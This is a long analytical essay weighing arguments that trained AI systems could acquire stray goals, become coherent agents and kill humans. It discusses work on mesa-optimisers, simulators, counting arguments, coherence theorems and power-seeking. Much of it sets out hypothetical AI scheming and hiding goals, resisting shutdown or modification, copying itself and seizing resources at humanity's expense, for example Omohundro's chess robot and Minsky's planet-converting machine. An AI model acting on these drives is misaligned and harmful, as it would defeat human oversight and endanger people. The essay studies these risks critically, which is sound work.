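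A capable language model could learn the necessary knowledge from text about machine learning. The long-range objective is harder to explain. According to the paper, it is unclear what conditions would encourage one, but the most plausible case is training in which good performance requires planning across episodes. Predicting a fixed collection of text never requires this, because the network's output for one document doesn't affect the next document.

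### Playing an agent without being one

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't, without having goals themselves. On this view, the network is a simulator, a general rule for how text continues, and it simulates the characters in the text. These characters can plan and persuade, but they disappear when the scene changes, and the network will continue an ambitious villain's story with his defeat as readily as with his success. The same network can simulate agents with any goals, though the network's capability limits how well they pursue them.

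janus also considers what one should expect if the network were really an agent that valued correct prediction. It would try to make text easier to predict when it had the chance, try to improve itself, and resist anything that would stop it predicting. janus had seen no evidence of such a player behind the roles. This was a reasonable reading of GPT-3, though a system that weak might have shown little sign of such a wish even if it had one. The test also covers only the wish to predict well, and splintering would leave a network with other goals.

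A larger gap in the argument comes from a condition in its opening summary. According to janus, GPT is a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning to the extent that what the trained network is really doing matches the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues' central concern is that one can't assume this match. *Simulators* describes well what a successful predictor would be like, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will produce one.

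In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky rejects the label "imitator" altogether. He imagines a person inventing nonsense words, and a mind that has read all her social media posts and can give a 20 per cent probability to her next word being "mongo". He guesses that this mind would mostly be inferring who is speaking and what she is thinking, and would do comparatively little to play her. Likewise, the thinking someone does to predict how a flint will chip is mostly not flint-like. Kulveit finds the example of nonsense words misleading, because a mind that could predict them would be so far beyond any system with realistic limits that intuitions about it are of little use.

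Part of this disagreement is about what "GPT" means. It can mean the network, which turns a text into a list of probabilities for the next token, or the longer process in which software repeatedly picks a token and feeds the lengthened text back in. The characters appear in the repeated process, while the inference that interests Yudkowsky happens inside the network at each step. But he has a point against the comparison with physics, because a network has to make inferences and the laws of physics don't. If the network contained a learned optimiser, it would be in the machinery that makes those inferences.

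### What immediate feedback rules out

porby (2023), in *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, bases a more detailed case for optimism on how soon each output receives its score. A system that learns a long game by reinforcement learning may have to take thousands of steps before any reward arrives. To score at all, it has to learn to do things only because they help later, and a great many goals are compatible with the steps in between. A predictor gets a separate correction for every token. Over a full training run this amounts to trillions of constraints on its output, and satisfying them takes no intermediate steps in the outside world.

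If we must describe such a network as having preferences, they are preferences about what to output in each context, and the network satisfies them as soon as it outputs the right probabilities. It would gain nothing by changing its surroundings. porby adds that it would have no internal conflicts to resolve, so there is "no greater coherence" for it to reach. The theorems that people cite for step 2 of the pessimistic argument would then hardly apply to it.

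porby is open about where this could fail. The constraints apply to the training text, and they do much less to settle how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A misaligned learned optimiser could survive there if training had somehow produced one. In the most plausible story porby could find, one part of a very large network comes under training pressures that look more like the game-player's than like the predictor's, because it has to take many internal steps before anything it does is useful. It picks up stray goals and a habit of working towards them. Training keeps it because it is good at some kinds of prediction. As it becomes more capable it performs well on further kinds, so that the network also relies on it when an unfamiliar input arrives.

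Several things would have to go wrong together for such an optimiser to develop. It must predict better than every rival mechanism that fits the dense feedback more closely, and the network must have room for goals that reach beyond a single run. The optimiser must acquire those goals early, when it can already recognise that it should hide them. The extra complexity must also be small enough for gradient descent to find. porby thought this path was hard and unnatural, though perhaps not impossible for an extreme kind of predictor, and expected a pure predictor to respond to strange inputs mostly with nonsense. There was very little data to test these expectations, so porby asked for experiments.

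Another of porby's reservations is about how people might use a predictor. A commenter pointed out, and porby agreed, that a good enough predictor could imitate ten clever people conferring at a thousand times human speed, and that somebody could connect the simulated group to the internet and give it a destructive aim. The disaster would be just as real, but it would come from a simulated agent and the person who asked for it, not from a hidden optimiser, so it would not be evidence for splintering.

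### Counting the networks that fit

A popular argument for stray goals is that many more objectives agree with the loss on the training data than agree with it everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that most learned optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of this argument on their book's website, where they attribute stray goals to the many ways to perform well in training.

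*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. The paper addresses scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, but the parallel applies to other counting arguments too. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and one experiment trained a network to add using only 992 of those pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 sums right has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of them get most other sums wrong. If training picked among these functions at random, no network would ever learn to add from examples, but networks do. Wider networks also usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more of the wrong functions.

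Training can also reach bad networks. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples but fail on others. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but close to coin-tossing on new ones, and their parameters were often near those that ordinary training finds. Yet ordinary training produced networks that scored 98.5 per cent on the new examples.

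Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat outcomes as equally likely whenever there is no obvious reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how one divides them up. Someone who lists every possible goal will conclude that scheming is nearly certain, while someone who lists only "it schemes" and "it doesn't" will put the chance at 50 per cent.

Their parallel shows that a count alone doesn't predict what training produces, but it is weaker evidence about stray goals in particular. The new sums are more problems of the same kind, so a network whose stray goal mattered only in unusual circumstances would solve them as well as any other network. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that good training performance also predicts performance on fairly different test data, but the situation of a system that has just gained the power to change the world would differ even more. A critic in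 the comments added that researchers had to find the techniques that prevent overfitting, so this success doesn't show that an unsolved problem will go away without similar work.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain goals that could be counted, because they think attributing a goal to a system is only a way of summarising its behaviour. They give the example of a hospital that uses a language model to propose surgical plans and a second network to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system has a search and an explicit inner objective. If it searched through an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to exploit quirks in the scoring, perhaps by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but they wouldn't expect it to blackmail the hospital. The example is a good reason not to assume that every inner objective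 leads to scheming, although the failure it describes would still harm patients who needed surgery.

### How training chooses between equally good predictors

When two networks have the same loss on the training text, the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Other things decide, including the design of the network, its starting parameters and which solutions small steps can reach. Let n be the number of equally good networks of some type, and w the average chance that training ends at any particular one of them. Then

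odds of a stray drive = (n with a drive × w with a drive) / (n without × w without)

A counting argument gives only the number of networks with and without a stray drive. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit in a network's shortest description halves the chance that training produces it. If there were 1,000 networks with a stray drive for every one without, and the drive took 20 extra bits to describe, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against a drive. If it took only 5 extra bits, the odds would be about 31 to 1 in favour. The outcome depends much more on how many bits a drive adds to the description than on how many different drives there could be.

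Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either side. Hubinger and colleagues think it favours learned optimisers, because search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. They think it also favours proxy goals, because some of the many possible proxies will usually be simpler than the true objective. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous, and that the known biases of real networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. But a stray drive doesn't have to be disguised, so this is a better argument against scheming than against splintering in general.

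The pessimists have to assume that some machinery that lowers the loss also gives the network a lasting drive of its own, and that separating the two would take extra parameters or make the predictions worse. They also have to assume that the drive does not harm predictions on the training text, and that gradient descent can reach the whole arrangement in small steps.

The optimists have to assume that a drive uses up parameters and computing time without improving any prediction, and that training tends to avoid such extras. They also have to assume that, at every level of ability, equally good predictors without drives exist and gradient descent can find them. If the best possible predictions required a planner with settled goals of its own, a network with such goals would have lower loss than one without them, and training would favour it.

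The optimists' assumption looks more natural for planning routines. The people who appear in human text have conflicting aims, and a planner with one fixed aim would model most of them poorly. The assumption is harder to defend for the machinery that allocates computation, because a fixed goal there wouldn't make predictions worse. But that machinery would become dangerous only if it started trying to control the outside world as well, and predicting recorded text doesn't train it to do that.

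## Whether greater capability makes preferences coherent

Suppose training does leave a network with a collection of stray drives, which might work against each other and achieve little. According to step 2 of the pessimistic argument, greater capability would turn them into coherent preferences about the future. Most of the support for this step comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and starts from the problems that inconsistent preferences can cause whoever has them.

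### Trading in circles

An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and 100 coins. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one coin, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a second coin to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. Now it owns A again and has 97 coins. After ten rounds it has 70, although it preferred what it received in every swap to what it gave up. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

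Any consistent ranking would have protected the agent from the money pump. Three things can be strictly ranked in six ways, and the pump gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

The money pump works only if the agent minds losing money and cares about what it holds rather than how it came to hold it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited this traveller, who wanted a trip. An observer who saw only the journeys and the payments couldn't tell the two travellers apart.

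### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about consistent preferences in the 1940s. It covers choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
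- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, so long as the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and always chose the lottery with the higher expected utility:

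expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is that outcome's utility. Suppose A has a utility of 1, C has a utility of 0, and the agent finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Then B has a utility of 0.7. The agent will give up B for the gamble if the chance of A rises to 80 per cent, but not if it falls to 60 per cent. Doubling all the utilities would leave its choices unchanged.

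The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, its choices can be described compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, yet ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among them. Those numbers can take any values, so an agent that wants to end human life and one that wants to knit scarves can both satisfy the axioms.

### From consistent choices to a prediction about AI

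Yudkowsky uses results of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. Training the nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the training could save an expected 99 more lives by doing the opposite, with $990,000 left over. If he cannot save more lives by rearranging his spending, his choices are consistent with some single price for a life, apart from complications with very large purchases. He need not have any price in mind, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the result concerns how an observer can view the behaviour.

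In a second example, Alice wants both apples and oranges. She has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She lost them because she traded at inconsistent rates. With consistent rates, she could have wanted a hundred kinds of fruit without losing anything. A system with many drives can therefore be coherent, provided that it trades them off consistently, and an AI could in principle keep every drive that splintering gave it.

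To reach step 2, pessimists add that a capable system will notice its own waste and remove the cause. Gillen illustrates this intuition with the examples of the ice cream and the free money on Tuesdays. Omohundro made the stronger claim that AI systems with goals would condense them into utility functions and protect those functions from modification. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an academic version of the argument, whose conclusion is that highly capable AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

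Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he suggests that a mind much more capable than a human's would look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. His suggestion is plausible for mistakes that the system has some reason to correct, but it doesn't establish what the coherent preferences would be about.

### Any behaviour maximises something

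Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the inference in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He showed that one can write down a utility function for any behaviour whatever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the system's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function gives a robot one point for each step it spends twitching. A robot that only twitches scores 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, while one that stops for a single step to plug itself in scores 999. The robot that only twitches maximises this function perfectly, and nobody can exploit it. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

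The trick works because the function covers whole histories. In the money pump, the A that the agent held at the start and the A that it held after three trades counted as the same outcome. If outcomes are histories, they are different, and the agent may simply like histories with a lot of trading. We can rule this out by assuming that the agent cares only about the state of the world at a given moment. But the argument then depends on that assumption, and Shah sees no reason to expect that every AI will satisfy it.

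Shah's conclusion is about what follows from intelligence alone. An agent could know how the world would develop and how to change it, and never act on that knowledge. He agreed that nobody would set out to build the twitching agent. But a pure predictor comes fairly close to being an agent that never acts on what it knows, since it may contain a detailed model of how one event leads to another and use it only to assign probabilities to text.

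Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses the effect of becoming more coherent. The pressure towards coherence acts on the preferences a creature already has. If Omohundro's traveller has circular preferences about cities and notices how much she is spending on taxis, she may settle on a ranking and stay in one place. Her behaviour then looks more like the pursuit of a goal. Coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but when a particular creature corrects its own inconsistencies, its existing preferences limit how it will behave.

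This reply shows that there is some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but not how strong it is. An agent that loses three coins a year to a money pump has little reason to spend a week reconsidering its preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a second essay from Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also points out that the arguments apply only to entities whose choices might thwart their preferences. Some entities may have no preferences of this kind, and they would face no pressure at all.

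Another defence of the coherence argument relies on training instead of reflection. Reinforcement learning in almost any environment scores an agent on the later results of its actions. A strategy that goes round in circles wastes moves and gets a low score, so training would remove a preference for circular histories. This is a good argument about agents that learned from such scores, and it explains why animals seldom behave like the agent in the money pump. But it adds a premise that Shah's opponents had left out, that training rewards results in the world, and this premise is false of predictive training on recorded text.

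### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other available strategy. People often cite theorems for this claim, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms.

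He thinks an agent can safely violate the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a career as a doctor and one as a musician. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary for doctors would make her prefer medicine. But many people would still have no preference between medicine and music, even though they prefer the better-paid medical job to the ordinary one. Utilities can't represent these preferences, because if medicine and music had equal utilities, the better-paid medical job would have a higher utility than music.

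Someone can have a gap like this in their preferences and still avoid exploitation by following Thornley's rule, which is never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Without the rule, the person could swap the better-paid medical job for music, then swap music for the ordinary medical job, because she has no objection to either swap. She would end up worse off by her own standards. Under the rule, she refuses the second swap and stays with music, which she doesn't consider worse than the job she started with.

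Later work proposes using such gaps as a safety feature. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have preferences between courses of events of the same length but none between courses of different lengths. The hope is that such an agent would not care when people switched it off. No utility function can represent the agent, because it lacks these preferences.

Thornley's examples have not convinced everyone. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* observes that he struggled in the discussion of his essay to say what such an agent would look like in a concrete situation. There is also a way in which gaps can be costly even without a trader. Suppose a system has one drive for apples and another for oranges, and accepts a change only if both drives favour it. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets:

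| Toss | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +3 |

If the system waits for the toss, it refuses either offer, because each would work against one of its drives. But committing beforehand to accept whichever offer comes up gains it one apple and one orange on average, which serves both drives. An agent with gaps in its preferences can make this commitment without filling them, since accepting an offer it has no preference about violates none of its preferences. For these two offers, though, it then behaves as if it had settled on an exchange rate between apples and oranges. A system that plans far ahead would have many such opportunities and might end up looking coherent in much of what it does.

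Thornley's criticism of the theorems is correct, but it is weaker as a reason for optimism, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without having complete preferences. It might have no preference between a world full of one useless object and a world full of another, and still prefer either to a world with people in it.

### Values that depend on context

Other critics doubt that minds develop in the direction the theorems describe. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* treats values as "contextual influences on decision making" that are active in some situations and not in others. Its pseudonymous author, DragonGod, points to fear, play and friendship, which mammals value for their own sake without an overall ranking. DragonGod calls the essay low-confidence speculation and asks those who disagree for evidence, such as systems that become more coherent with more training.

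Preferences that depend on context aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who is generous to friends and drives a hard bargain at work may have a single ranking that takes into account who they are dealing with. Conflicts can arise when the values active in one context also concern what happens in another. A person who sets an alarm on Sunday night and puts the clock out of reach is acting on Sunday's values to limit how far they can act on Monday's. If each day's values concerned only that day, they would not conflict.

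This also limits how far Gillen's example of the money on Tuesdays applies. The agent regrets on Wednesday that it ignored the money, because it still cares about what it owns. An agent that cared about money only during a particular conversation would not regret ignoring it afterwards.

A commenter on the essay suggested that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about a great deal. But the commenter thought they won't want to maximise one function in every situation, since that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod asked another participant whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of some simple utility function. People who love their families and also enjoy music have a reason to refuse, because such a function could leave out one or both.

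Someone who refuses the pill can still build a machine that maximises. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI development, an AI with many conflicting drives puts off deciding which are its real goals. It designs a successor whose only aim is to make the world safe for the first AI. This is a reasonable warning that incoherent minds can produce coherent ones, as humans might. But it assumes that the first AI already cares about its own future.

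One sceptic in a separate online discussion questioned whether capability and coherence come from the same activities. People who want to be more capable earn money, befriend the powerful and take courses, while those who want to be more coherent go for long walks and think about what they have really wanted over the years. The first group mostly learns about the world and the second about themselves, and any real mind has limited time to divide between the two. Both people and language models also pick up a large tangle of habits before they can reflect on any of them.

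The sceptic admitted that this was far from a proof. Another participant replied that people who are good at getting things done are mostly coherent while they do it, and that coherence here means avoiding choices that leave you with less of everything you want. Sohl-Dickstein's comparison, mentioned earlier, supports the sceptic. How consistent language models are has to be determined by experiment.

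### Coherent tasks and incoherent minds

The strongest answer to the sceptic was that coherence comes from the task. A complicated project takes many steps, and all of them have to serve the same end. Suppose a system has a chance q of losing sight of its aim at each step. The chance that it keeps the same aim for n steps in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 per cent, the system gets through 100 steps with its aim intact about 37 per cent of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Any process that reliably finishes projects of that length must therefore drift much less often, or detect and correct its drift. AI companies want systems that can finish long projects, so they have a commercial reason to look for either property.

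The process that keeps to the aim may include more than the network. It can also include written instructions, a list of remaining steps, and a program that keeps directing the network back to the list. Similarly, a construction company can spend six years building a bridge even if few of its employees care much about bridges and many leave before it opens. The sceptic found this version of the claim more plausible than the original, and concluded that researchers should worry less about goals stored in a network's parameters and more about what happens during a particular run.

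Defenders of step 2 also argue that if a network has several drives and some of them concern the long term, those drives will plan ahead, bargain with each other and bring the short-sighted ones under control. The sceptic answered that new data and the network's surroundings may shape it more than its present drives do, and that the other drives might gain from opposing an ambitious one. Neither side offered measurements. The argument also assumes that some drives already concern the long term.

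For a base model, the relevant process is predicting one token after another. This process can produce a character who follows a plan for hundreds of pages, because characters written by humans generally do, but the plan comes from the text and is little evidence of the network's own preferences.

### Preferences about the future and preferences about outputs

Preferences about the future and preferences about outputs can both be fully coherent. The first kind ranks later states of the world, regardless of what the system has to do to reach them. The second kind ranks the outputs the system could produce now, given its input text.

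Suppose two predictors each receive an offer. If the predictor makes one prediction worse now, raising its loss by 1, someone will make its next million predictions slightly easier, lowering the loss on each by 0.001. The first predictor prefers the lowest total loss over its future, so it accepts, because the offer adds 1 to its loss now and removes 1,000 later. The second prefers only to output the probabilities that best fit each context, so it refuses this offer and will refuse every similar one.

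The second predictor didn't make a mistake by refusing the offer. Refusing would have been a loss if it cared about the total, but it doesn't, so a trader has nothing to sell it. More intelligence wouldn't change its answer, because it didn't refuse out of misunderstanding. The first predictor, by contrast, has a reason to stay in operation and to influence what it will have to predict.

Predictive training favours one kind of coherence. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. That person should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 on heads and $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and pay out $1, so the person loses $0.30 however the coin lands. A language model's final step rules out this error by forcing its probabilities for the next token to add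 up to 1. Training also reduces conflicts between the model's probabilities and the evidence in a text, because such conflicts raise the training loss. A better predictor will therefore usually have more coherent outputs, which could easily be mistaken for the kind of coherence that step 2 requires.

That kind of coherence doesn't even include agreement between texts. A predictor should expect an astronomy textbook and a flat-Earth pamphlet to contain different statements.

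The two kinds of preference can be hard to separate in theory. Every action leaves some physical trace, so one could restate a wish never to use one's little finger as a very complicated wish about the position of every particle in 2050. Real agents also have both kinds. Many people would rather not lie even when they are confident that the lie would work and nobody would find out, and the same people save for retirement. Step 3 of the pessimistic argument depends on whether any part of a system's preferences gives it a reason to control what happens later.

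Pessimists reply that useful systems need to reason about consequences. In a 2021 dialogue, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed researcher Richard Ngo's proposal for systems that aim to produce plans with certain properties, rather than aiming only at results in the world. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require thinking about outcomes and obstacles. By Shah's account, Yudkowsky accepted that the systems Ngo proposed are possible but expected them to be difficult to build, because the restrictions tend to weaken the reasoning that makes a plan work. Yudkowsky also thought that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous even if people carried it out themselves.

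That danger is real, but it doesn't depend on the planner's preferences. A network can work out good moves for both sides of a recorded chess game without preferring either side. The pessimists need the stray drives of step 1 to get from reasoning about consequences to caring about them, and at least some of those drives must concern the future.

Even then, it is unclear what would make a base model's drives coherent. Gillen expects pressure toward coherence both during training and while a system operates. During training, if two parts of a network make conflicting predictions about the next word, the conflict raises the loss and gradient descent adjusts them. A conflict over what the world should look like in 50 years raises the loss only if it affects the predictions, so training would otherwise leave it unresolved. While the model operates, its parameters stay fixed, and nothing it works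 out in one text carries over to the next. A system that rereads its own notes, or continues to train on its own conclusions, could preserve a resolution once it reached one. Step 2 is considerably more plausible for such a system, provided some of its drives already concern the future.

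## Whether alien preferences would leave room for humans

Even if a system far more capable than people ends up with coherent preferences nobody chose, step 3 of the pessimistic argument still needs a reason why this would kill people. A system could want to fill the world with lists of prime numbers without wanting to hurt anyone. Pessimists argue that it would kill people anyway, because they would be in the way or using something it wanted, and it wouldn't care enough to work around them.

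### A chess robot that stays switched on

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explained self-protection in terms his nine-year-old nephew could follow: a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on.

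The other behaviours follow in the same way. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to play chess, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), having copies in scattered places would make the loss of any one copy less serious, but each copy would still protect itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The robot would also play less chess if somebody made it love draughts instead, so it has a reason to prevent that change. None of this requires the robot to fear death or love money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same few means serve most goals.

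Omohundro assumes that "play good chess" means the robot wants there to be as much good chess as possible, which gives it a reason to stay on. A robot that only wants to make a good move in whatever position is in front of it doesn't have that reason, because being off tomorrow doesn't make today's move any worse.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward.

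They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change its starting state. The fraction in front only sets the scale. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there can choose the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine such states within one step, its power would be 9/10.

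The main result comes from pairing reward functions. Suppose an agent faces a fork where the right-hand path leads to a copy of everything on the left, and to more besides. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards on the left with those on the copy produces a function that makes right the better choice. Every function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so going right is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any set of rewards. In many environments, an agent that shuts down has one possible future and an agent that stays on has several, so staying on corresponds to going right.

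*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the proportion to at least three quarters in one toy environment, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. A proportion that small could arise if an agent has a million final states to choose from, only one of them is "off", and each is equally likely to carry the highest reward.

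"Most reward functions" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, and training doesn't pick a rearrangement at random. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in counting arguments about networks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a state's power depends on which reward functions are likely. By their definition, the shut-down state has the most power if one is certain that the agent is rewarded only for being in it.

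The theorem also assumes that rewards attach to states, so it doesn't cover the twitching robot described by Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, which gets points for actions after particular histories. The result also depends on the discount rate, γ. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and in the paper's example, left and right are then equally likely to be best if rewards are drawn in the same way for every state. The theorem describes optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend it to policies that real systems learn. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

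The theorem supports Omohundro for agents that care about later states of the world, if their goals vary widely enough. It gives no reason to think that training will produce such agents. "Power" in the theorem means having options, and Pac-Man keeps his options by staying alive, without harming any human. An argument for human extinction needs the further premise that, in our world, the agent would have more options without people.

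### Death as a side effect

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early example of how this could happen. He imagined a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, that converts the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. It does this because people and the planet are made of matter it can use, not because it is hostile to people.

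The system could also kill people at an earlier stage, as a precaution, because they might switch it off or build a rival. Humans could also go extinct as a side effect of another goal. A machine pursuing as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Earth would then receive infrared radiation instead of sunlight, and crops would fail.

### Whether nearly right would be good enough

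Yudkowsky has long argued that preferences close to human ones would not be enough for a good future, because human values are "fragile". If the system's preferences left out boredom, the best possible future by its standards might be one excellent experience repeated for ever. If they left out contact with reality, it might be people in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If they left out consciousness, it might be a flourishing world with nobody to experience it.

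In an earlier essay, Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind this, and the closest he could find was a form of Goodhart's law called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value agrees fairly well with the true one among familiar options, but the agreement breaks down in the far larger space of options that a very powerful optimiser searches. Learning that some world scores highest on the wrong measure then tells you nothing about its true value, so you should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco. It makes no difference which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs.

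Carlsmith thinks the argument has gaps. It needs an account of when and why the two measures diverge, and it sets no minimum on how large an error must be to matter. It would therefore apply between people too. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each build a universe that the other found worthless. Some of Carlsmith's own friends think a life of bliss inside an experience machine would be fine, which would make their ideal future a catastrophe by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than that if they had such power. If he's right, some differences in values are survivable, and the pessimists have to show that an AI's would be too large. That may well be true, since people share bodies, genes and upbringing that no AI has, but the argument from fragility doesn't establish how large the differences would be or how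 large a difference humans could survive.

Katja Grace points out that Yudkowsky's "slight" changes are of a special kind, in which one whole component of value is missing and the rest are intact. In her 2022 counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, she compares values to faces. Someone specifying a face in writing might forget the nose, but a network that learns from photographs produces faces with noses. Her point about how learned concepts go wrong is fair, but producing a typical face is an easier test than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction with cats. A classifier can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs reliably enough to be useful, even if the image it would rate as most cat-like of all possible images would look nothing like a cat to us.

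Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely heavily on the old thesis because he doesn't expect current methods to come that close. He expects a system to get some human values roughly right in training, but he expects the most extreme version of what it learned to look very different from what anyone hoped.

People might survive even if a system wanted a universe that we'd find worthless. It could still leave one planet alone if doing so meant giving up little of what it wanted.

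### The price of a little sunlight

It would be very cheap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, and it catches this share of the Sun's output:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth, given how much else there is. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replied in 2024 with the example of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that amount. He could easily spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase much more than his wealth would. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things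 until he was broke, he would make fewer than three billion purchases, a small fraction of those possible.

Trade would let people keep their sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the work didn't always cover the cost of their hay. Economists since David Ricardo have known that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but this result assumes that both sides go on existing. Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia saves an hour by trading,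 but it might gain more by taking Sylvania's land.

His reply succeeds against the argument he was attacking, since an indifferent machine wouldn't leave resources for humans just because the Solar System is large. But people are in danger only if the machine is in fact indifferent to them and wants even the half-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

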